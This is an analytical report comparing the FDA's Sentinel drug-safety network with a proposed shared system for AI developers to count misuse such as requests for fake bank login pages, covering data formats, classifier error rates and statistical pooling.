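| Smallest count shown | 5 (counts from 1 to 4 appear as "under 5") |
| Deadline | Two days after the period ends |

The retention period determines the deadline. The query covers four weeks, or 28 days, so a developer that deletes text after 30 days would start to lose the first week's records if it missed the deadline. The query includes refusals because someone refused by one system may then try another. An account that asks every week appears in all four rows, so adding up the rows would not give the number of different accounts.

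Developer A runs the program, checks the output and returns this table:

| Week | Matching accounts | Accounts that asked for any web page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 398,000 |
| 2 | 43 | 401,000 |
| 3 | 37 | 401,000 |
| 4 | 52 | 404,000 |

B, C and D return tables in the same layout. The centre puts the matching accounts together:

| Developer | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
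| A | 40 | 43 | 37 | 52 |
| B | 22 | 19 | 22 | 30 |
| C | 12 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 84 | 76 | 112 |

The total averaged 80 in the first three weeks and then rose to 112, an increase of 40%. The number of accounts asking for any web page stayed close to 800,000 a week across the four developers, so the centre can rule out general growth. The rate rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 matching accounts per 10,000. The change at each developer was small. D, for example, had 12 matching accounts instead of its usual seven, which would give its staff little reason to investigate. The centre would still need a statistical test to decide whether the combined rise is more than chance variation.

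Even if it is, the centre cannot tell what caused the increase. The 32 extra accounts might belong to one fraud ring or to 32 unconnected people. A security course's phishing exercise or a popular video tutorial could raise the count at all four companies. The centre also cannot tell how many people are behind the accounts, or whether anyone put a fake page online.

The threshold for small counts could make the result useless. DARWIN EU's *Principles & Policies* allows a minimum count where a partner's local rules require one, and the British network in *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* hides any figure below a minimum that each site sets. With a minimum of 10 instead of 5, D would have reported "under 10" for three weeks and then 12. The centre could not have calculated D's increase or an exact total for the earlier weeks. A threshold that works for hospital records may be too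 high for this purpose.

The tables also contain commercial information, because the denominators show how many customers use each system to build web pages. Sentinel usually leaves out its partners' names, but anyone who knew the relative sizes of the four companies could probably still work out which was which.

The centre could learn more by asking for the same counts by bank or by hour, but dividing D's 12 accounts that way would soon leave some counts below five. It would be more practical to ask each developer to examine its own matching accounts. A's investigators could read the conversations from its 52 accounts and separate the students from the likely criminals without showing the centre any text. They still wouldn't know whether the same people were using B, C or D.

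## What drug-safety networks have delivered

The FDA keeps a fairly frank record of when Sentinel is useful, partly because the law requires it to check whether ARIA could answer a question about a possible harm before ordering a manufacturer to study it. The Sentinel Operations Center compiled the results from 2016, when Sentinel's pilot became a full system, to 2021. It counted "safety concerns", each pairing one product with one possible harm, so a study of three blood thinners and one kind of bleeding counts as three.

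### How often Sentinel could answer

The FDA considered using ARIA for 330 safety concerns in those six years. It analysed 133 of them (40%) in ARIA and judged the system inadequate for the other 197. By the end of 2021 it had finished work on 54 of the 133.

ARIA did worse at replacing manufacturers' studies. Of 187 concerns that might have led to an order for such a study, the FDA sent only 22 (12%) to ARIA instead. Many of these concerns come up while the FDA is reviewing a new drug, before insurers have any records of patients taking it. Even the 40% figure may be too high, because the FDA generally documents ARIA's shortcomings only when it orders a manufacturer's study, so the count may leave out some questions that ARIA could not answer.

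Sentinel has grown since then, but more data has not solved this problem. Its records covered 788 million person-years (one person's records for one year) at the end of 2021 and over 1.3 billion by April 2024. In its second assessment, the Sentinel Operations Center reports another 134 concerns between 2022 and 2024 for which ARIA was inadequate. The list of risks that ARIA studies in place of a manufacturer grew from 22 to 26, but the same 11 drugs appear in both versions. The FDA had completed 16 of the 26 assessments by the end of 2024. It had also planned ARIA studies of six other drugs for which it was not considering an order, and all of those were still in progress.

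Drug industry representatives expected ARIA to replace more of their studies as it matured, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 4 December.

### Why ARIA was inadequate

The table lists the main reasons and the closest equivalent of each in AI logs. The FDA could record several reasons for one concern, so the figures add up to more than the number of concerns.

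| Reason | 2016–2021 | 2022–2024 | Closest equivalent in AI logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing structured clinical data, such as test results | 89 | 60 | Facts the shared format leaves out, such as whether an agent's command worked |
| Tools unable to do the analysis | 82 | 1 | No standard program for the question |
| Information held only in free text | 73 | 25 | The prompts and answers themselves |
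| No validated definition | 72 | 25 | No tested rule for recognising a fake bank login page |
| Medical codes unable to express the condition | 60 | 43 | Categories that cannot separate a fraudster from a security trainer |
| Too few cases | 57 | 3 | Very rare misuse, such as work on biological weapons |
| Linkage to unavailable data | 52 | 21 | Another developer's accounts or a bank's fraud reports |
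| Too little follow-up time | 44 | 25 | Text deleted after 30 days |

The two periods are not directly comparable because the later figures exclude concerns mainly about pregnancy outcomes. These concerns became common after the FDA began asking for database studies of drugs that might affect a fetus. They often required a search for any kind of harm, which Sentinel's tools could not do until 2019. The fall from 82 to 1 therefore reflects both a real improvement and a change in what the table includes.

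Most of the remaining problems come from Sentinel's reliance on insurance claims. Insurers collect claims to pay bills, so a claim may show that a patient had a blood test but not what the result was. Desai, Matheny and colleagues explain in *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* (2021) that much of the missing detail is in doctors' notes, X-ray reports and hospital discharge summaries.

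AI logs have almost the opposite problem, because a developer may have every word of a conversation but very few coded facts about it. Nearly every question about misuse would therefore depend on free text. Language models can now read that text in bulk, an advantage that Sentinel lacked in 2016. But someone would still have to check what the models flagged, and the text would not show whether a user had put a fake page online.

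Sentinel's validated definitions of serious infection and lymphoma made six of the first 22 replacement studies possible, but a definition that is good enough for one question can be too loose for another. Sentinel also had a validated rule for finding progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, and about 90% of the cases it identified were real. The FDA still judged ARIA inadequate for eight concerns about the disease. The agency wanted either a review of medical records or a rule developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the people who would be taking the drugs. A misuse rule tested on one developer's customers could face the same objection at another developer.

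Congress told the FDA in 2019 to add health records covering at least 10 million people. The resulting database covered more than 25 million by December 2025. It contains test results and some doctors' notes, but it is much smaller than the claims network, which limits its use for rare harms. Sentinel also relaxed the rule that only summaries leave the data holder, choosing partners for the database partly because they could share raw data with investigators under formal agreements. To answer the most difficult questions, Sentinel thus moved towards the kind of access that a query network is supposed to make unnecessary, and AI developers would probably find that much harder to accept.

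### What the FDA did with the answers

Sentinel's results informed label changes for 12 of the safety concerns assessed by the end of 2021. They also supported meetings of the FDA's outside advisers on 11 concerns and public safety communications on five. The most common result was that the FDA took no action. The pattern was similar from 2022 to 2024, when the FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel. For 17 of them, it decided that no action was needed, while four contributed to label changes and one to the withdrawal of a product.

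In the December 2025 minutes, the FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016 and 12 label changes. A single study can involve several analyses, and many analyses only count how many people take a drug, so the ratio of label changes to analyses is not a success rate.

One of the label changes is a good model for measuring how often a shared failure occurs. Patients usually take low-dose methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, and taking it too often can kill them. Sentinel combined its data with a review of medical records and found that 0.4% of patients were taking it at the wrong frequency. In 2019 the FDA revised the label to warn about the mistake and removed a more complicated dosing schedule. AI developers could measure the rate of a known failure in a similar way if they agreed on what counted as a failure and how to count total uses.

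A decision to do nothing can be just as useful, because other sources of evidence exaggerate some risks. Omachonu and colleagues found that in the first year of reports on esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and deaths by suicide were all unusually frequent compared with reports for other drugs. But patients who receive esketamine have severe depression that other treatments have failed to relieve, so they were already at high risk. When researchers compared the reports with those for another antidepressant, the excess of attempts and deaths disappeared, although the excess of suicidal thoughts remained. A regulator that acted on the raw reports might have frightened patients away from a treatment they needed.

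Regulators can also use reassuring results to remove a safeguard. The schizophrenia drug clozapine can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so from 2015 a safety programme required documented blood tests for patients taking it. Sentinel measured how many people took clozapine and how well doctors followed the testing rules, and its investigators reviewed the records of patients who had lost white cells. After seeing this and other evidence, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation requirements were unnecessary, and the FDA ended the programme in June 2025.

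After a news story about a dangerous prompt, an AI network could similarly check whether many people were using the prompt. A low count would be less reassuring than in medicine, though, because fraudsters have a reason to word their requests to evade the rule.

### Dabigatran and rotavirus vaccine

Sentinel's two best-known cases date from its pilot, Mini-Sentinel, so they are not among the 330 concerns. One involved dabigatran (Pradaxa), a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The agency soon received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding. Warfarin, the older alternative, also causes bleeding, but doctors had little reason to report such a familiar side effect.

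The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare people who had just started dabigatran or warfarin, and its staff published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. For every 100,000 days of treatment, they found 1.6 cases of stomach or bowel bleeding on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the figures were 0.8 and 2.4. The large number of reports therefore didn't seem to mean that dabigatran was the more dangerous drug.

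The dispute was about whether the comparison was fair, because the rates were not adjusted for differences between the two groups, and doctors may have kept older or sicker patients on warfarin. In the main trial before approval, about 1.5% of patients a year had stomach or bowel bleeding on the standard dose of dabigatran, against 1.0% on warfarin. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, which did adjust for such differences, also found more major stomach and bowel bleeding on dabigatran, by about 28%, but about two-thirds less bleeding inside the skull. A fuller Mini-Sentinel comparison in 2017 found no clear difference in bleeding outside the skull. The first count usefully showed that dabigatran was not causing an exceptional amount of bleeding, but it was probably misleading about the stomach and bowel.

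A raw count of AI misuse could mislead for the same reason. If one developer's customers are mostly professional programmers and another's are mostly students, their rates of requests for fake login pages could differ even if the same proportion of their users were criminals.

The rotavirus case involved a much rarer harm. In 1999 the manufacturer withdrew the first American rotavirus vaccine because it could cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The makers of a replacement, RotaTeq, tested it in about 70,000 infants and found no increase in intussusception. Mini-Sentinel's vaccine programme then examined records from three insurers covering about 1.3 million doses, including roughly 508,000 first doses. The investigators checked whether intussusception was more common soon after a dose than several weeks later in the same infants, which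 removed the effect of lasting differences between children, such as family background. They also adjusted for age, because the risk changes quickly in the first months of life, and checked possible cases against medical records.

They estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from 0.2 to 3.2. At that rate, we would expect only about half an extra case among the roughly 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial, so the trial had almost no chance of detecting the problem. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2013.

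A separate network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, did not find a clear increase. Across about 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq, it recorded eight cases within a week of vaccination, compared with about seven expected. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published both studies in the same 2014 issue. Their results do not necessarily conflict, because Mini-Sentinel's estimate was consistent with a very small risk. But even with data on more than a million doses each, the networks left considerable doubt about the size of the effect.

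This is the best evidence that combining records can reveal a harm too rare to detect in one source. It depended on a specific suspicion raised by an earlier vaccine, a condition that usually sends a baby to hospital, and medical records that could confirm it. Investigators of a fraud campaign spread over four AI developers would probably have none of these.

### Searching for harms nobody suspected

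From 2018 to 2021, Sentinel's centre sent its partners 170 descriptive analyses and 31 comparative ones. The network was testing suspicions that came from elsewhere. The centre sent no signal-identification analyses, which search for unexpected harms, although the tool for them had existed since 2019.

The FDA ran three pilot searches in 2022, on semaglutide for diabetes and weight loss, erenumab for migraine, and filgrastim-sndz, which raises white blood cell counts. It chose drugs with at least 25,000 new users. The software used a method called tree-based scanning to look for groups of related diagnoses that were unusually common after people started the drug.

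The semaglutide search produced alerts for nausea, diarrhoea and constipation, which are known side effects, and for obesity and sleep apnoea, which many people taking the drug already had. One erenumab alert was for disease of the blood vessels in the brain. Staff examined individual patients' histories and found little reason to think the drug was the cause, which they could not have determined from the summary counts. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* notes that the FDA did not treat any alert from the three pilots as a new signal.

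The FDA now runs these searches routinely and had covered eight products by December 2025. According to the September 2025 assessment, two searches had produced alerts that the agency opened as possible new safety signals. It closed both at the first stage of review.

The searches may still be working properly. The FDA chose widely used drugs that it already knew a lot about, and finding their known side effects suggests the method can detect real ones. But there is not yet an example of Sentinel discovering and confirming a harm this way. The wider record is similar. A review of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019 found that only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data (data on patterns of illness in a population), and most of those analyses followed up suspicions first raised elsewhere. When researchers searched British primary care records, they closed more than 400 of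 about 500 statistical signals during initial checks.

Looking for an unknown misuse campaign is much more like these searches than like the rotavirus study, so medicine offers little evidence that it would work. If four in five alerts were false alarms, as in the British result, each AI developer might need investigators with time to read conversations that turned out to be harmless.

### Time and money

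Some of Sentinel's quickest answers come from data outside the network. FDA staff can set up a simple analysis of how people use a drug, and the centre's staff run it on a single commercial database within a week. The median DARWIN EU study, by comparison, takes almost five months.

A full investigation can take years. In 2019 an interim report from a pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs that keep people awake, might cause heart defects in babies. Sentinel found no link in analyses over the next year. The FDA then asked about other birth defects, and a 2022 analysis found no link with those either. The agency was still reviewing that result when the centre published its assessment in September 2025. Publication adds delay. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, which drew on five Sentinel data partners, did not appear until 2026,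 although its data analysis finished in August 2023.

Drug companies help pay for Sentinel through user fees to the FDA, but the industry has struggled to find out the full cost. At a meeting on 10 December 2025, its representatives asked for total spending for each year from 2018 to 2025, split between user fees and the federal budget. The FDA replied that these were historical costs and that the request for bids on the next contract would be a better guide to future ones. It disclosed the budgets for two projects in the current five-year programme: $14 million for work on drug safety in pregnancy and $2.25 million for a method of detecting bias. Without the total, it is impossible to calculate what the FDA pays for each completed study or label change.

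The law that authorises the user fees expires in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the FDA published proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026, but Congress must pass new legislation before the FDA can collect the fees. During the negotiations, the FDA proposed keeping Sentinel's annual operating funds at their existing level and spending part of them on ten staff, who would replace contractors in running analyses in the next version, Sentinel 3.0. At a later meeting, the FDA said that it and the industry agreed on a "back-to-basics approach". The database of health records may not survive in its present form. The FDA told the companies that lessons from the database would be valuable to Sentinel 3.0 even if the design changed.

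## A common format for AI usage records

Before the four developers could run the query about fake bank login pages, they would have to convert their records to a common data model. One developer might store a whole conversation as a single record while another stores each message separately, and they might mark refusals differently or not at all. Medical records vary in the same way because, as *Centralized and Federated Models for the Analysis of Clinical Data* explains, their structure reflects each institution's procedures. The common data model removes these differences by specifying which tables and columns every partner must fill in and which codes may go in them.

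### Original codes or a single vocabulary

Sentinel alters its partners' records as little as possible. A diagnosis keeps the code that the doctor or hospital put on the bill, and a prescription keeps its US drug code. The Sentinel Operations Center says this avoids losing detail in translation. The approach suits insurance claims, which use a few well-documented coding systems and are heavily audited because payments depend on them. It makes more work for whoever writes a query, because they have to list every code that could mean the condition. A study that spans October 2015, when American hospitals moved to a new edition of the disease codes, needs two lists.

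To use OHDSI's model, OMOP, each partner first has to translate the codes in its records into standard vocabularies, such as SNOMED for diagnoses and RxNorm for drugs. In *Association of Hemoglobin A1c Levels With Use of Sulfonylureas*, a diabetes study that used OMOP, the number 201826 stands for type 2 diabetes. A query for that number finds patients with the disease whichever coding system their hospital used, which makes international studies much easier.

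Translating records from one coding system to another can blur distinctions. *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index* compared two lists of codes for the same illnesses, one in US billing codes and one in SNOMED. The lists differed on 695 codes, 560 of them because several billing codes had merged into one SNOMED code. The merging added 138 relevant codes that the original list had missed, including some for migraine accompanied by a stroke, but it also added 422 irrelevant ones.

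Some codes have no equivalent. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* could translate only 62.5% of the drug codes used in British records, although those codes covered about 93% of the drug records. The codes it couldn't translate were therefore mostly rare, which suggests that a network meant to find rare misuse could lose relevant records in conversion.

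It is unclear how much these losses matter in practice, but the damage seems to depend on how coarse the target categories are. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* cites an evaluation by Hripcsak and colleagues in which translating billing codes to SNOMED made little difference to which patients a study selected. In *Lost in transformation*, kidney specialists rated 39% of translations into Phecodes (broad disease groups for genetics research) as poor, but found no poor matches among the codes that had a SNOMED equivalent.

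An AI network could copy Sentinel for facts that a developer's systems record automatically, such as the time of a request or the name of a tool. It would need something closer to OMOP for types of misuse, since each developer has its own labels and no billing system has required developers to use the same ones.

### Checks before a query runs

OMOP has more than 3,000 automatic checks for converted data, according to *Integrating real-world data from Brazil and Pakistan*. They cover conformance (whether the date column contains dates), completeness (how many values are missing) and plausibility (whether any patient died before being born). Where possible, staff correct the conversion program and run it again. Repeated checking has improved the data in PCORnet, according to *Assessing and improving research readiness in PCORnet®*, but the remaining problems come from how doctors enter information.

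An AI network could look for tool calls that don't belong to any request, or for a developer whose weekly traffic halves without explanation. These checks would catch a broken conversion, but not a classifier that had put thousands of harmless conversations in the wrong category, because the column would still contain valid codes. Desai and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where two hospitals can use the same column to mean different things.

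### A minimal model for AI logs

A first version for AI developers could have six tables. Each would have a key that identifies a single row, and most would also contain the key of another table so that a program can find related rows.

| Table | One row for each | Key | Refers to | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Account | account_id | – | Type (consumer, business, reseller or test), opening date, dates for which text is available |
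| Sessions | Conversation or agent run | session_id | account_id | Start and end, product, end-user code if the business customer supplies one |
| Requests | Message sent to the model | request_id | session_id | Time, model version, whether the model refused, location of the stored text |
| Tool calls | Command the model issued | call_id | request_id | Tool, type of action, whether it worked |
| Enforcement actions | Step taken against an account | action_id | account_id | Date, warning or ban, reason, whether a person decided, result of any appeal |
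| Labels | Category assigned to a session | label_id | session_id | Category, score, classifier version, date |

The text would stay in the developer's existing storage, and the requests table would only point to it. Labels need their own table because a session can belong to several categories and a developer may classify it more than once. Similarly, version 8.2.0 of Sentinel's model includes a "Feature Engineering" table for information from unstructured health records (Sentinel Initiative, *Sentinel Common Data Model*).

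To answer the bank query, the program would find every label for "fake bank login page", use each label's session_id to look up the date and account, and remove test accounts and accounts without stored text. It would then count each remaining account at most once per week. It would calculate the denominator the same way, using the broader label "asked for a web page".

Usage records need to include the dates for which text is available. Sentinel builds its model around enrolment, the period when an insurer would have received a patient's bills. Without it, an analyst couldn't tell a healthy patient from one who had changed insurers. Likewise, an account may have no labels because its user did nothing wrong or because the developer deleted its conversations, and an analyst needs the dates to tell which.

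Sessions would also be hard to define consistently. A chat has an obvious beginning, but business customers often send API requests without saying which ones belong together. The network would need a shared rule, such as starting a new session after a 30-minute gap. If one developer used a ten-minute gap instead, it would report more sessions for the same activity and therefore a lower rate of misuse.

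### What existing standards could supply

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity. Its conventions for generative AI, *Gen AI*, list fields for the conversation, the model requested and the model that replied, the messages, the number of tokens, and each tool call with its arguments and result. These fields would fill much of the requests and tool calls tables. The conventions also include fields for an evaluation's name, score and label, which could hold a classifier's output.

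The list contains no field for an account's type, its payment method or a ban. The project designed the conventions mainly for the companies making the calls, which want to know why a chatbot is slow or expensive. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider's name in every record. Message text is optional and comes with a warning that it probably contains sensitive information. In April 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status, so a network that adopted them would have to expect changes.

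STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format that security teams use to exchange descriptions of attackers, campaigns, malicious software and indicators such as web addresses. A developer could use it to tell others about a fraud ring it had already identified. But STIX describes threats, so it is poorly suited to recording the 398,000 accounts that asked developer A for a web page in the first week, since nearly all of them were harmless.

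MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, could supply some of the categories. It names and numbers techniques for attacking AI systems, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and extracting a model's abilities through its API. These techniques cover distillation well but not most fraud.

The developers would have to write most of the list of misuse categories themselves. Their usage policies are a poor starting point because they differ between companies and change over time. In 2024, for example, Anthropic prohibited using Claude for political campaigning (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Its count of "policy violations" would have included requests for campaign leaflets that another company might have allowed. Categories that describe what the user asked for, whether or not it broke a rule, would be easier to compare.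 Even a mature vocabulary may need many additions. *Learning important common data elements from shared study data* reports that the American health study All of Us adopted OMOP and still created 5,743 concepts of its own.

### Turning conversations into categories

Medical claims already have codes when they reach Sentinel, but a classifier would have to assign the list's codes to conversations.

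Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early system for categorising conversations in bulk. It works in several steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The answers are called facets. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model converts one of the written answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
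3. A standard algorithm called k-means groups nearby embeddings into clusters.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models to leave out personal details, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the final summaries. It put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so ten million would have cost roughly $4,900 at 2024 prices.

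Clio's best result for this purpose was finding a network of accounts producing search engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found the network because many accounts had asked for keywords on the same topic and their requests formed a large cluster. For safety work like this, Anthropic turned off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and let a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. A developer could do that internally, but it couldn't send the resulting clusters to a coordinating centre.

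Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also warn that it might overlook misuse spread subtly across requests to different models.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups put their own questions to it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that researchers can now write multiple-choice questions, whose answers the system adds up, and open questions, whose answers it clusters. Anthropic warns that two runs of an open question on the same data produce different clusters, and that each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% cover several topics. The cluster labels also tend to exaggerate harm. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and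 offers no "nothing" option, the model will find a problem every time. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

Each developer could run a tool like Clio on its own logs to discover new kinds of misuse. The network's members could then agree on a fixed definition of each kind and count the cases that fit it. A fixed definition matters because a count based on clusters could rise or fall when the software grouped the logs differently from one week to the next, even if the amount of misuse hadn't changed.

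Privacy is also a concern. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries Anthropic was about to publish, and could not. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) conclude in *CLIOPATRA* that such layered safeguards are not enough without a formal guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes a redesign that uses differential privacy to provide one.

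### How a small error swamps a rare event

Misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose two developers each have 10 million sessions, of which 100 are misuse, and each runs a classifier that catches 90% of the misuse. The first developer's classifier also wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions, and the second's wrongly flags 0.01%.

| | Looser classifier | Stricter classifier |
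|---|---|---|
| Misuse sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Misuse caught | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary sessions flagged by mistake | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Total reported | About 10,090 | About 1,090 |
| Share of reports that are real | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The two developers have the same amount of misuse, but one reports about nine times as much as the other, even though both classifiers judge at least 99.9% of ordinary sessions correctly. The looser classifier would also make a sharp rise in misuse hard to see. If misuse doubled to 200 sessions, the reported total would rise by less than 1% with the looser classifier and by about 8% with the stricter one.

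The bank query has the same weakness. In the first week, Developer A counted 40 matching accounts among the 398,000 that asked for a web page. A classifier that wrongly matched one harmless account in 10,000 would produce about 40 matches even if all 398,000 were harmless.

In principle, the coordinating centre can correct for known errors. If N is the number of sessions, R the number reported, s the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the share of ordinary sessions that it wrongly flags, then

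estimated misuse = (R − f × N) ÷ (s − f)

For the looser classifier this gives (10,090 − 10,000) ÷ 0.899, or about 100, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. If f were 0.11% and the centre believed it was 0.10%, the developer would report about 11,090 sessions and the estimate would be roughly 1,200. To measure f to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 380,000 ordinary sessions, and the uncertainty in the estimate would still be ten times the amount of real misuse.

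A correction is therefore practical only when the behaviour is fairly common or false alarms are extremely rare. Desai and colleagues likewise want definitions of health outcomes to be especially good at avoiding false positives.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings, which gives an idea of which conversations cause errors. The two broadly agreed across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These figures don't measure error rates directly, because the comparison relied on the other model's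 ratings being correct. But the results suggest that programmers' ordinary work would cause some of the false alarms on the bank query.

### Making the counts comparable

Every developer could run its classifier on a shared test set of conversations, with answers that experts had agreed on, and publish the error rates. This would reveal large differences with little effort. It would be much less useful for measuring very small error rates, since 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce only about ten false alarms from the looser classifier and one from the stricter. The members would also have to keep the test set secret and replace it regularly, or developers might train their classifiers on it and criminals might study it.

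Finding conversations that resemble real traffic is harder. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Similarly, software that reads doctors' notes can perform well at one hospital and badly at another. A test set drawn from the members' own logs would be more realistic, but they would have to pool some private conversations.

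If all the developers ran the same classifier with the same settings, two identical conversations would normally get the same label. Outsiders could inspect an open version and small companies could use it for free, but a fraudster could also download it and reword a request until the classifier no longer flagged it. Sharing the classifier only among members would reduce that risk, though a copy could still leak. Each developer would still need to measure its own error rate, because different traffic would produce different numbers of false alarms.

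Human reviewers could read a sample of the sessions that each classifier flagged and estimate how many were real cases. With 500 sessions from each developer, they would expect to find about four or five real cases at the first and 41 at the second. Scaling these counts up to all flagged sessions gives roughly 90 real cases at both developers, so the ninefold difference disappears. But each real case in the first sample adds about 20 to the estimated total, so finding three instead of five would lower the estimate from about 100 to 60.

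Review is probably the most valuable of the three remedies because it uses the developer's real conversations. One person would need about 17 hours to review 500 sessions at two minutes each. Reviewers at every company would need the same written instructions. Some of the material would distress them, and they could not read text that a business customer holds in its own storage.

Reviewing flagged sessions doesn't reveal what the classifier missed. With 100 misuse sessions in 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.1 real cases, so reviewers would probably find nothing. Sampling heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold, or that a different classifier flagged, would work better. That still wouldn't find misuse that every classifier scores as harmless, so the share of misuse caught will usually be a rough estimate.

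Developers could reasonably start with a private shared classifier for one or two common behaviours, with each developer reviewing a few hundred flagged sessions a month. They could then use the test set to quickly check the classifier whenever someone changes it.

### Definitions that age

These error rates would not stay correct for long. A rule written to catch people who ask a chatbot for a fake login page may miss an agent that copies the real page and edits the file itself, because the conversation might never mention a login form. Criminals also change their wording when a system refuses them, and each new model attracts different users.

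Medicine changes more slowly, but updating a common data model is still a lot of work. After Sentinel released version 8 of its model in December 2020, its staff had to produce new versions of the analysis tools and guide partners through converting their data again before anyone could query it (Sentinel Initiative, 2021). Sentinel now maintains both version 8.1.0, which has 18 tables, and version 8.2.0, which has 19.

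An AI network could run a new classifier alongside the old one for several weeks. If the old version found 80 matching accounts and the new one found 120 in the same week, the centre would know that the extra 40 came from the change in software. Recording the classifier version with every label would keep analysts from mistaking that jump for a rise in misuse.

The overlap would not correct older figures. When Sentinel improves a definition, partners can apply it to records from years ago. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can keep their old labels but cannot reclassify them, so each important change of definition would start a new series of counts with about a month of history.

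## Telling a coordinated pattern from chance

In the last week of the bank query, the four developers counted 112 accounts asking for fake login pages, up from an average of 80 a week over the previous three weeks. Such counts vary even without a campaign, because unconnected people sometimes ask for the same thing in the same week. Before anyone reads conversations, the coordinating centre needs to know how large an increase could occur by chance.

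### What adding the counts together gains

If many people act independently and each has a small chance of making a matching request, the weekly count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually is from its average, is the square root of that average. For the pooled average of 80, this is about 8.9, so the rise of 32 is 3.6 standard deviations. Chance would produce a rise that large in about four weeks out of 10,000. None of the four developers saw a rise of even two standard deviations in its own count. However, the average is estimated from only three weeks of data, and allowing for that lowers the pooled figure from 3.6 to about 3.1.

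The arithmetic is easier to follow if the developers are the same size. Suppose each expects 20 matching accounts a week and a campaign adds nine at each. Pooling makes the excess four times as large but only doubles the standard deviation:

| | One developer | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accounts | 20 | 80 |
| Added by the campaign | 9 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Excess in standard deviations | 2.0 | 4.0 |
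| Chance alarms if 10,000 patterns are checked | About 228 | About 0.3 |

A network would check many kinds of behaviour, so a developer that investigated every excess of 2.0 standard deviations would have hundreds of false alarms. The figures in the last row come from the normal curve, which slightly understates how often chance produces a large excess in small counts. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 340 and 0.9.

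A developer could instead raise its own threshold to four standard deviations, or 38 accounts, but it would then have about a 6% chance of noticing this campaign in a given week. The pooled count would have about a 50% chance of reaching its own four-deviation threshold.

Pooling can also make a campaign harder to detect. If all 36 extra accounts are at one developer, that developer sees an excess of 8.0 standard deviations, while the pooled excess is still 4.0. When a campaign is spread evenly over k of K equal-sized developers, pooling gives a clearer result only if k is greater than the square root of K. With four developers, a campaign that uses two of them is equally visible either way. With six, the number of Frontier Model Forum members, each of the two developers would see it more clearly alone. "No Bell" is an example of a two-developer campaign, since it used ChatGPT and apparently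 Gemini.

The centre should therefore test individual developers and smaller groups as well as the total. But four developers give 15 possible combinations and six give 63, and every extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

### Looking every week

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on 52 separate weeks, has a 93% chance of producing at least one. Sequential testing sets a higher threshold in advance, so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%.

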